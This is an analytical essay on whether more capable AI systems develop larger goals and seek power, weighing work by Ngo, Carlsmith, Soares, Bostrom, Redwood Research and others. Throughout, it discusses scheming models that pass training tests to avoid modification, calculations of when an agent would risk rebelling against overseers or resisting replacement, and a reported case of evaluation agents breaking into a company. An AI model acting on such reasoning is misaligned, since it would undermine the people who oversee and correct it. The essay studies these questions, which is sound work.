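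"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that institutions adopt new technology slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, since 40% of US adults were using it in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but the difference between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it still matters.

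Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. A sepsis-detection tool from the company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. After failures like this, a hospital has good reason to test the next system carefully, even if that system is better.

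This history is evidence of delay, but electricity eventually transformed industry, and a change can be large even if it takes 40 years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that adoption can be slow but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

Institutions may hold AI systems back less than they hold people back. One reason is that AI systems can be copied. A human ruler depends on soldiers, officials and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI working toward the same goals, in ways that people might find hard to prevent or even detect. Such copies could replace many of the subordinates whose trust a human leader has to earn. They would still need electricity, bank accounts and workers to unload trucks, so they would depend on outsiders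 until they controlled these things themselves.

AI systems might also learn political skill, though Barak and Edelman doubt that talent for leadership is as measurable or transferable as talent for chess. Steve Jobs, for example, did far better at Apple than at NeXT, his other computer company. They also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion, since even a very clever person can have trouble getting a dog to give up a bone.

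Narayanan and Kapoor make the more precise prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled humans already do both nearly as well as possible. The prediction about persuasion is deliberately narrow. They discount an experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. An AI could therefore be much better than any human at raising donations without proving them wrong.

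However, an AI might not need to be unusually persuasive. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website imagines an election in which only one of two candidates can talk individually with every voter. That candidate would have a large advantage even if both were equally good at conversation.

The most important reply is that people may give AI systems power, so the systems may not have to take it. Luna, the Andon Labs agent, was able to hire two workers because the firm had put it in charge of a store. Another of Patel's readers expects people to give AI models more autonomy as the models become more emotionally intelligent.

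Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage companies from deploying poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many errors to be good for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has the best safety record, became the leader, while Cruise lost its license and fell behind. But they also describe a constant temptation to let AI systems do larger tasks from start to finish. They think that when people have to approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a formality or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They recommend audits and monitoring instead, which would leave routine decisions to the AI.

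The disagreement is therefore largely about what happens to firms that delegate too much. If their mistakes are serious and show up quickly, as in aviation, competitors will learn to be careful. If the mistakes are rare or appear years later, the firms that delegate most may outcompete the others first, and by then they may find it difficult to operate without the AI. An owner can legally take back authority from a system that runs the whole business, but doing so might force the business to close.

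Institutions can also prevent an outcome altogether if the people whose permission an agent needs keep refusing. How much this limits an agent depends partly on whether it respects the refusal. Amodei observes that many things can't be done without breaking laws or harming people, and that an AI with good values wouldn't want to do them. An AI without those values might try, and then only practical obstacles such as locks, passwords and police could stop it.

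### Ceilings on intelligence and on physics

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence has an upper limit. In comments quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, any further improvement is tiny. He doesn't think even smart people have reached the limit, and he expects machines to have other advantages, including faster processing and perfect recall. Nobody has shown that he is right, but even if he is, capability could keep increasing after intelligence had stopped.

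The laws of physics set firmer limits, but most of these are far beyond anything people do today. The speed of light, for example, hardly matters to a company with offices on several continents, but a probe orbiting a star 1,000 light-years away would have to wait at least 2,000 years for an answer after reporting a problem. An agent working on that scale would have to give its probes good instructions before they left, or let them make their own decisions.

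## Whether more capable systems come to want larger things

An autonomous probe a thousand light-years from home will act on whatever goals it has, but we can infer little about those goals from how far it has travelled. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis leaves open whether the agents people actually build come to want larger things as they become more capable, which depends mostly on how training shapes them.

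Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Any goal the model has comes from these adjustments, from the human writing it learned from earlier, or from the instructions people give it later, rather than from a final goal that someone wrote into it.

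### Goals learned in small settings

A model that may one day run a company for ten years won't be trained by running companies for ten years, so training can't directly select for goals on that scale. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* argues that large goals are likely to appear anyway, because an agent's goals are built from its concepts, and an intelligent agent's concepts extend to new cases. An agent that learned to value something in a simulation may value its counterpart in the much larger real world. One that always earned its reward by gathering resources might come to aim for as many as possible. Agents that trained by competing in a small game might keep trying to beat each other when the stakes are global.

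Ngo's later essay *Value systematization* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a girl who hates to see a dog kicked or a horse whipped may decide that she objects to suffering itself, and come to worry about fish in another ocean. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for AGIs to acquire broad goals that would give them a reason to take over. Capability matters because an agent needs some intelligence to notice what several values have in common. But a simpler value isn't always a larger one. For instance, "My family comes first" is simpler than a long list of duties, but it concerns only a few people.

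Human history is the main evidence that goals grow in this way, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. People evolved in small groups, and some now pursue worldwide causes. But Ngo himself points out that humans took over the planet without anybody planning centuries ahead. Many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, so small wants can add up to very large outcomes. He also notes that evolution gave people a direct drive toward power, which makes it hard to tell how much of their striving comes from reasoning about larger goals.

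Ngo also thinks that goal-directed agency is a set of abilities that won't develop unless training selects for them. His evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Wanting things feels effortless to us because our ancestors survived by acting on the world, but it may be harder to build a machine that has desires than one that does scientific research.

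Other pressures favor larger goals. In a complex, open-ended environment, agents that consider the distant effects of their actions will usually score better, and in a competitive one, agents benefit from planning further ahead than their rivals. But Ngo finds the overall effect of competition hard to predict, because among humans it also led to altruism. On his account, two equally capable systems could have goals of very different sizes if developers had trained them differently.

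### Goals without a time limit

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses whether a model will care about anything that happens after an episode, which he defines as the period whose results directly affect the model's training. For example, if developers score a model on math problems after five minutes, the episode lasts five minutes.

One reason to expect more capable systems to want larger things is that goals don't have time limits by default. If a model has five minutes to work on a problem and learns to want it solved, it may still want it solved after the five minutes are up. Developers would have to do extra work to make the model indifferent to everything after that point, and they may not know how.

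Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to collect gold coins. Its goal might be to collect them in this episode or over all time. Until it learns that other episodes exist, both goals lead to the same behavior, so training can't favor either one.

If this is right, the agent's goal never had a limit, and greater capability only lets the agent pursue more of it. To an observer, this would look exactly like growing ambition, and it could be just as dangerous.

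The main objection is that training penalizes a model for giving up reward now for something later. Carlsmith imagines the math model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. The letter would get a low score, and training would make such letters less likely. Developers can also set up tests of this. Suppose the coin collector can have ten coins now, or six now and twenty after the episode ends. A model that wants coins over all time takes the second option and scores six instead of ten, so training corrects it.

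This test works only while the model doesn't understand its situation. A model that understands training might take the ten coins to avoid being modified, and wait for a better chance. Once a model can reason this way, passing the test is no longer good evidence of a short-term goal.

It is also unclear what units a model's time limit would be in. During training, the model may measure time in simulated steps or words produced instead of hours. If an assistant has learned to finish every job within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute or be spread over several years. Carlsmith thinks this ambiguity makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

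However, a goal can be small even if it has no time limit. A model might care that its answer is honest without caring about the answer's consequences. The math model might always value the problem being solved, but there is little left to do once it is.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could lengthen a goal directly. A model with a short-term curiosity sometimes loses points by following it, while a model with a long-term goal might score perfectly to keep training from changing it. But training works by tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the score, and making the curiosity slightly longer-term probably wouldn't. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly altering his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve, as when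 some thought that eyes couldn't evolve.

The length of training episodes matters for all of these arguments. Jemal Young, a contributor to LessWrong, quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah as saying in June 2026 that developers run reinforcement learning "over a week at most". Shah thought it natural to predict that models would learn to grab short-term reward. Young contrasts this with a statement from OpenAI the following month that its models may act on their own for days or even weeks, and wonders whether episodes have become longer too. OpenAI was describing models in use, so its statement doesn't show whether training episodes have changed. But developers who want agents to work for months have a reason to train them on longer tasks, and if they do, Shah's prediction would be less reassuring.

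### Steering toward a target

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI's ability to complete long tasks tends to go with wanting things. He says an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps steering back toward a target whatever obstacles it meets. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

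Long tasks involve surprises that no one can foresee, so an agent must be able to recover from them to complete such tasks reliably. If wanting consists of such recoveries, then more capable agents want things more. This seems right, and it agrees with the calculation that an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can complete plans ten times as long.

But how persistently a system pursues a goal is separate from how large the goal is. The blender in the pantry is very persistent about one portion of apples, but it need not pursue any others. Likewise, a chess program looks for a new route to checkmate after every move by its opponent, but its goal never extends beyond the game.

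Soares's argument does support a minimum size for an agent's goals. An agent that can steer a project for a year must respond to what will happen a year from now, so in his sense it has a goal that extends at least a year ahead. It doesn't follow that the goal continues after the project ends. A builder may spend two years overcoming every obstacle to finishing a bridge and then stop. An AI agent might similarly take each target from its instructions and drop it when the work is done.

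In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Young notes that some of them accepted "permadeath" to complete their task, and concludes that models can care more about a goal than about surviving. An agent that gives up its own future for a task doesn't seem to be saving itself for something larger. However, the agents were working as a group, and a group can pursue a goal long after some of its members have stopped. Young suggests that OpenAI's training in coordination may explain their behavior.

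### Values in new situations

If you discovered that our world is a simulation running on a computer in some larger universe, you would probably care a great deal about whether someone was going to switch the computer off. Neither evolution nor your upbringing prepared you for that question, but you could answer it immediately from the values you already have. Some people conclude that any mind with a rich set of values will find projects in any area it considers. An agent is rarely completely indifferent between two options, so when it notices a new one, it will often prefer it to doing nothing.

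In this argument, unlike the one about time limits, capability directly affects what an agent pursues, because a more capable agent has more options. Suppose each option has a 1% chance of being one the agent prefers to leaving things alone. If the agent can think of only one option, it will probably do nothing. If it can think of 100, the chance that it prefers at least one of them is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%.

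The calculation assumes that the options are independent, which they may not be. An agent could have a general preference for leaving alone whatever nobody has asked it to change, and that preference would rule out all 1,000 options together. People have preferences like this. A house guest, for example, can think of many improvements to the kitchen without making any of them.

Current AI models behave more like the guest. Young observes that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". Helpfulness has no natural end, so one might expect a model that had learned to be as helpful as possible to go on forever. Perhaps the models have learned that stopping is part of being helpful, since continuing after people have what they need would not help them. Young accepts, though, that a goal such as maximizing users' engagement might have no stopping point.

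One could reply that today's models stop because they lose track of long tasks, and that a more capable model with the same values would continue. If so, newer models, which can work for much longer, should already be less likely to stop. To test this, researchers could give successive models a task with a clear end and far more time and money than it needs, then record what each model does with the rest. They would have to exclude work spent checking the result, since that may serve the original task.

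### Open-ended work on request

Large goals may also arise because people ask for them. A company might tell an AI system to make the business as valuable as possible, or a government might tell one to make its citizens healthier. Neither instruction has an obvious stopping point. This is probably the most dependable of the arguments, because it doesn't depend on training going wrong.

Ngo expects economic pressure to favor training that produces the most goal-directed systems, because the broader a task is, the more useful it is for an AI to work out its own way of doing it. He also expects researchers to deliberately aim for AIs with longer-term goals. He thinks an AGI will need "the capability and motivation" to choose actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades if it is to do the work of a chief executive.

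Under this argument, more capable systems have larger goals because customers assign them larger goals. Nobody puts an agent in charge of a chain of shops if it can't run one refrigerator. A survey of AI systems might then find that the most capable ones nearly always have the largest goals, even though capability had not changed their motives. Anthropic's shopkeeper came to serve New York and London because people decided to expand the business.

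It matters whether such a goal is final or instrumental. If an AI's final goal is to do what its owner asks, then a ten-year project is only a means to that end, and the AI will abandon it when the owner changes her mind. Ngo acknowledges that even a highly goal-directed AI might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people. But if he is right about chief executives, developers will want a system that cares about the company's results, because one that waits for instructions misses opportunities. A system that cares about those results for their own sake might not welcome being told to stop.

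Customers also pay for work that ends, since most jobs have a deadline and a budget, and an agent that keeps improving a finished report wastes computing power. So demand will produce some systems with open-ended goals and many more with ordinary ones. Whether that is safe depends on how much power the systems with open-ended goals have, since even one might cause serious trouble.

### Accounts on which motives stay local

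Redwood Research's behavioral selection model treats training as a kind of natural selection among motives. A motive gains influence over an AI if the behavior it causes is reinforced. An AI that scores well might want a high score for its own sake, want something in the distant future and see a high score as a way to get it, or have a mix of habits and small desires that happen to score well together. All three can produce the same behavior in training, so selection alone doesn't determine which one an AI ends up with.

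*AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, suggests that the most strongly reinforced strategy may be to try to get reinforced, which would mean the system wants a high score. A system with that motive might have a very small goal however intelligent it was, because its developers could easily give it a high score. Or it might want to keep getting high scores forever, which would make the goal open-ended. The forecast also considers other possibilities, including that the system adopts the goals its developers wrote down, or a distorted version of them.

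To picture the patchwork, consider two delivery robots that travel from a warehouse down a ramp, along a street and up to a customer's door. The first wants to reach the door throughout the trip. The second wants to reach the ramp while it is in the warehouse, the street while it is on the ramp, and the door while it is on the street. On an ordinary day both do the job perfectly and behave identically, but only the first has a goal that covers the whole trip.

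If AI agents are like the second robot, a large plan may fail partway through. An agent that tried to take over the world would soon be in circumstances unlike any in its training, where its wants might change unpredictably. That would greatly weaken arguments for instrumental convergence, which generally assume that an agent will want the same thing next year.

A counting argument suggests that most possible agents would want different things in different situations. There are six ways to rank three outcomes. If an agent can have a different ranking in each of ten situations, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, and the ranking stays the same in only six of them. Hägele and colleagues similarly argue that systems that steadily pursue one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. They conclude that we shouldn't expect an AI to be such a system without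 considerable effort.

Developers do make considerable effort, however, and they don't choose models at random. Training already produces models that can write, which a random model can't do. The obstacles Soares describes also give the first robot an advantage. If somebody blocks the ramp, it looks for another way out, while the second robot keeps heading for the ramp. Training on varied obstacles will favor the first robot, and longer tasks contain more obstacles. An agent that reliably completes long projects is therefore less likely to have wants that change from one step to the next, although its wants may still change between projects.

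Hägele and colleagues also include a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations. The more intelligent some people judged an entity to be, the less coherent others tended to judge it. This is evidence about people's impressions. An ant may seem single-minded simply because it does so few things, while a person with one lifelong ambition may seem less so because they also do unrelated things, such as eating lunch and answering letters.

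The engineer Eric Drexler proposed designing AI systems so that each has only a narrow goal. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could get superhuman performance from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. To develop a rocket engine, one service might propose designs, another simulate them and a third look for faults. The collection would be able to pursue larger goals without any single service having to want them.

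Drexler's proposal shows that great capability doesn't require great ambition, but developers may not choose to build AI this way. Somebody has to divide up the project and combine the results, and customers may prefer to give that job to a single agent too. OpenAI's description of models that act alone for weeks suggests that the market is at least partly moving in that direction. Even if developers do build AI as separate services, Ngo sees no reason why the traits of a goal-directed agent have to be found within one neural network, so a collection of services might pursue a goal that no single service has.

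### Measured preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied how language models' preferences change as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

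From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. If x averages one point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

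The fit improved steadily with capability, which the researchers measured by scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Contradictions, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a painting, and a painting to a parrot, also became rarer. Random answers would produce this kind of contradiction in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. They were also more likely to value some situations as steps toward others, and in open-ended questions they named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

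These results are evidence that more capable models have more orderly preferences, but orderly preferences can be about small things, as when a person consistently ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. The study's findings on time and power are more relevant to whether more capable systems come to want larger things.

To measure how models value the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 immediately or a different sum after one to 60 months. The later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000. For each delay, they estimated how much later money a model considered as good as $1,000 now. They then compared two formulas for the present value of a dollar that arrives in n months:

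exponential: (1 − r)ⁿ  hyperbolic: 1 ÷ (1 + kn)

Here r and k measure impatience. The exponential formula reduces value by the same percentage every month, while the hyperbolic one reduces it quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better, as it does people. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

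That inference is doubtful, because a discount curve's shape doesn't determine its steepness. Two models could both have hyperbolic curves, but $1,000 in five years would be worth about $32 now to one with k = 0.5 and $625 to one with k = 0.01. The first would give the future little weight. A model with an exponential curve and r = 0.01 would be far more patient, valuing the same money at $547. The hyperbolic curve does retain more value over very long periods, but the experiment covered only five years. After a century, $1,000 would still be worth about $1.66 at k = 0.5, compared with less than one cent for the exponential model.

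Hyperbolic discounters also tend to change their minds. At k = 0.5, an agent would rather have $1,500 in 14 months than $1,000 in 12. A year later, it would rather take the $1,000 at once than wait two more months for the $1,500. Such an agent would have trouble carrying out a long plan unless it found a way to commit itself in advance.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers left models without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis. The choices also concerned only money, which a chatbot can't spend, so the answers may reflect what the models have read about people. And someone who takes a sure $1,000 over a later $1,500 might still care deeply about the climate in 2100.

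Mazeika and colleagues rated the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared the ratings with the models' utilities. The correlation was moderately high for non-coercive power, but it did not change with capability. With some exceptions, more capable models were more opposed to coercive power. If more capable systems came to want larger things, one would expect at least one of these correlations to rise, so these results are evidence against the motive reading. The evidence is not strong, because developers train their models not to express a desire for coercive power, and a more capable model may be better at recognizing what a question is meant to test.

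The study also offers slight evidence of open-ended goals. When the researchers varied the quantity of something good, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well. On such a curve, going from one to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each extra unit adds less, but the total has no limit. A finite range of quantities isn't enough to establish whether the curve would continue forever. Preferring to save more lives in a hypothetical question is also different from planning to save them.

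The preferences of more capable models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, the goals of future systems may depend as much on human writing, which includes both large and modest ambitions, as on how intelligent the systems are.

The researchers also described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more, especially when the reversal affected something they valued strongly. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Still, an agent with a settled aversion to such changes would have a reason to protect its goals, which would make any large goal more durable.

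It is unclear how settled these attitudes are, since the models could answer only with a single letter. When Hägele and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason at length and asked it the same question about being disconnected many times, it responded differently almost every time. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so they don't contradict each other. But a model with a firm wish to stay switched on would presumably have given much the same answer each time.

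## Small goals pursued by large means

An agent whose goals never grow may still have reasons to act on an ever larger scale. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them and counting the right number, it still can't completely rule out that it miscounted or that its memory of making them is false. If it cares about nothing else, checking again is always worth slightly more to it than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, uses his term "infrastructure profusion" for the result. The agent turns most of the resources it can reach into equipment for pursuing its goal and leaves little for anybody else.

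The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That is a fair reply to the motive reading, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, which has no wish to dominate anyone and whose final goal remains as modest as it was at the start.

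### The price of one more check

Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. When it finishes the first batch, the number has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each check, including any repair, cuts the chance of error tenfold.

| Check | Chance of error afterwards | Gain from this check |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4th | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| 5th | 0.000005 | 0.000045 |
| 9th | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
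| 10th | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The agent stops when it would lose more than it gains by making another check. If it loses 0.0001 on each check, it stops after four, because the fifth would gain only 0.000045. If greater capability reduces that loss to 10⁻⁹, the agent stops after nine. The goal is the same in both cases, and the agent makes more checks only because it loses less on each one.

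Five extra checks would not be a catastrophe. The number of checks only slightly more than doubled when the penalty per check fell by a factor of 100,000, because each check was so effective. The agent would use far more resources if errors were harder to reduce. Suppose that after using r units of resources it still has a 1/r chance of error, so that it needs ten times the resources to cut the error tenfold. If each unit carries a penalty of c, the agent does best by using 1/√c units. That is 100 units when c is 0.0001, about 32,000 when c is 10⁻⁹, and ten billion when c is 10⁻²⁰.

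How much effort an agent puts into a small goal depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping. Recounting paperclips probably stops helping soon, but protecting them against everything that might ever happen to them could take far more effort.

Bostrom's agent never stops because it has no other goal that its resources could serve and it isn't in a hurry. Real agents use electricity, and one participant in the guide's discussion doubts that anyone would pay the bill for a machine that never finishes deliberating. But the bill would restrain the agent only if its owner could still turn it off, or if the agent cared about the money.

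A deadline helps more. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. The guide lists short time horizons, along with goals that need few resources and an aversion to risk, among the features that make large efforts less worthwhile. The agent can still take large precautions before midnight, though. A deadline also fails if the agent really wants to be certain about the paperclips, since it could go on increasing its certainty forever.

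### Goals that look satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares extend this argument to agents with many goals. They claim that one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable, and this can apply even to an agent with no large ambitions. If Anyone Builds It describes two ways a goal that looks easy to satisfy could lead an agent to use everything within its reach. One is the paperclip agent's endless search for certainty. The other is the wish to protect something until the end of time, which would give an agent a use for defenses against aliens who might turn up millions of years from now. The supplement argues that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be like this.

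It compares our situation to that of chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, and many people try to protect them, but both chimpanzee species are endangered because people also want land and wood. People can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up the land they already have, and a superintelligence could likewise take the Earth as well as the rest of the universe.

The comparison shows that indifference can do as much damage as malice. It is weaker evidence about small goals, because the demand for land and wood comes from billions of people who want many things, whereas an AI with a small goal might want only to keep one car red.

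Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even an AI that needs only a few solar systems will start with the Earth, because the AI is already here. It might also regard people as a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. This second reason doesn't depend on how many resources the AI's goal requires, so it also applies to the red car.

These arguments establish that more resources would nearly always be worth something to such an agent, but not how much. The ninth check on the paperclips was worth less than a hundred-millionth as much as success, and almost any competing consideration would outweigh a gain that small. The most important is probably the risk of losing what the agent already has.

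### A gamble for a little more

Suppose that an agent already has a satisfaction of 1 and sees a way to raise it to 1.01 by seizing resources that people are using. If the attempt fails, they shut it down and it ends up with 0. When its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth 1.01 × p on average, and doing nothing is worth 1. The agent should act only if

p > 1 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.990

An agent with a 90% chance of success would refuse, because the attempt is worth only 0.909, but with a 99.9% chance it would accept, because the attempt is then worth about 1.009. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the preference for more never goes away, but until the agent is almost certain to succeed, it behaves like one that wants no more.

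The risk of failure restrains weak agents more than strong ones, because greater capability raises the chance of success. An agent could behave well for years and then stop as it becomes more capable, without any change in what it wants. Its past behavior would be poor evidence about its future behavior, because its chance of success would never have been so high before.

Whether an attempt is worth the risk also depends on how much the agent could gain. If success would double the agent's satisfaction, it needs only a 50% chance of success for the attempt to be worth trying. If success would multiply its satisfaction by 100, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Agents that already have most of what they want are therefore much easier to deter than agents that have almost nothing.

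All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe. If there is a 5% chance that the agent's owners will replace it anyway, doing nothing is worth only 0.95, and the required chance of success drops from 99% to about 94%. Even if the agent had nothing to gain because its satisfaction was fixed at 1, it would prefer any plan with more than a 95% chance of keeping it there. On the means reading, then, an agent whose goal has a firm upper limit acts to avoid a loss, and how much it does depends partly on how secure it thinks it is.

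### Paying an AI to be content

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy those AI preferences that are easy to satisfy relies on the same arithmetic. In its example, an AI called Alex wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Its developers give it the full reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Alex would then risk a great deal for little gain by attempting a takeover.

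The deal depends on how much Alex trusts the developers. If Alex gets 99% of what it could ever want and is certain that this will continue, it needs a 99% chance of success before it rebels. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the developers will keep their word, a 59% chance of success is enough. The post therefore recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments. Its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a certain $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. The model largely denied having such preferences, but the author made a donation anyway.

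Redwood Research acknowledges that this approach has limits. An AI may have ambitious preferences as well as ones that are easy to satisfy. If 90% of its unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy, satisfying that part leaves the other 10% to drive its behavior. The post compares this to a government whose citizens oppose it, where people who no longer have to struggle for food have more time to organize a rebellion. An AI might also overestimate its chances and rebel too early. Or it might become less useful, for example by giving up on a hard bug because it already has what it wanted.

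The most important limit here is that the method is meant to work only temporarily. According to the post, it is implausible that a vastly superhuman AI would stay under its developers' control just because they kept it content. Payment can raise the required chance of success to 99%, but a sufficiently capable agent could still exceed that.

### Laziness and penalties

Developers might instead build an agent that stops as soon as its result is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing and observed that people do it all the time. An agent that needed to be only 95% sure of its million paperclips would stop after the first check in the table. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* thinks any sensibly designed mind would work like this, and wants everybody to forget about paperclip maximizers.

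Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's laziness would last. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to their book, uses the example of a person who hates to do more work than necessary and gets a chance to create a tireless servant. Creating the servant may be the laziest option available. Their shorter page *Can we just make it lazy?* states the conclusion as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A lazy AI wouldn't object to building an energetic one, or to removing its own laziness, if that were easy.

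The argument is strongest against an agent that picks any plan that is good enough. Suppose that one in every 1,000 such plans involves building an agent that tries harder, and that the first agent chooses among the plans at random. It will almost certainly not build one during its next task, but over 5,000 tasks the chance that it builds at least one is more than 99%. After that, the first agent's willingness to settle for a good-enough plan no longer limits what happens.

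An agent that actively minimizes its effort would usually not build a new mind to get paperclips, because building and supervising one is much harder than ordering them. But a task that is too much trouble for a weak agent may be trivial for a more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about people they have met who say they have no great ambitions. They ask whether these people would still use a reliable genie to wipe out malaria, since someone might well do so if it took ten seconds, even if they would never spend ten years on the problem.

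Yudkowsky and Soares also give a deeper reason. They think pushing the world toward a target is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. If developers penalized an AI for doing too much, they predict this would be a "surface patch" that failed once the AI became a superintelligence. Nobody can test this prediction yet. Today's models generally stop when they finish a job, which doesn't refute a prediction about superintelligence, but little direct evidence supports it either. Their commercial argument is easier to check. Companies sell agents that keep trying when a task gets difficult, and a lazy agent would be worth less.

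A penalty on side effects works differently, because it discourages further action even when greater capability has made that action easy. If developers penalized the paperclip agent 0.0001 for every check, it would stop after four checks, however easy checking became. Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggest limiting the energy the agent may use, the computing steps it may take and the area it may touch. One proposes telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or stopping it from going on as usual.

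It is hard to define what counts as a disturbance. If the agent has to keep the world as it found it, it has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If it has to keep the world as it would have been without the agent, it needs to predict that accurately, and it may refuse to do useful things, such as treating a patient, because they change what would otherwise have happened. The penalty would also have to cover the actions of any other agents that the agent built or hired, because otherwise it could use them to cause the disturbance.

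### Whether useful power is worth pursuing

The paperclips and the red car are examples of a more general claim, that power is useful for nearly any goal, so capable agents will seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes that inference. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. If a superintelligence's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology would make you wait longer.

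One might answer that a superintelligence could acquire power so easily that it would be worth the trouble. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and that we can't know in advance what an alien mind doesn't want. This is a good reply for some drawbacks, since an AI might find acquiring land distasteful for reasons we can't guess. It is weaker for the risk of failure, because failure is a drawback for almost any goal, and greater capability reduces that risk more or less by definition.

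Gallow also tests the general claim mathematically. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, to represent our ignorance of what the agent wants. When the agent has two actions to choose from, each is equally likely to be the better one. But with three or more, actions that leave less to chance have an advantage. The value of an action with one certain outcome can be very high or very low, while an action with many possible outcomes is worth their average, which is usually close to the middle. The uncertain action is therefore less likely to be the best.

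When the random values follow a normal curve, an action's spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. The effect is modest in Gallow's illustration, where the agent chooses the most predictable of three actions about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

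He finds two other biases, towards keeping present desires and towards actions that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival, resources or better technology. A new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive than by shutting itself down.

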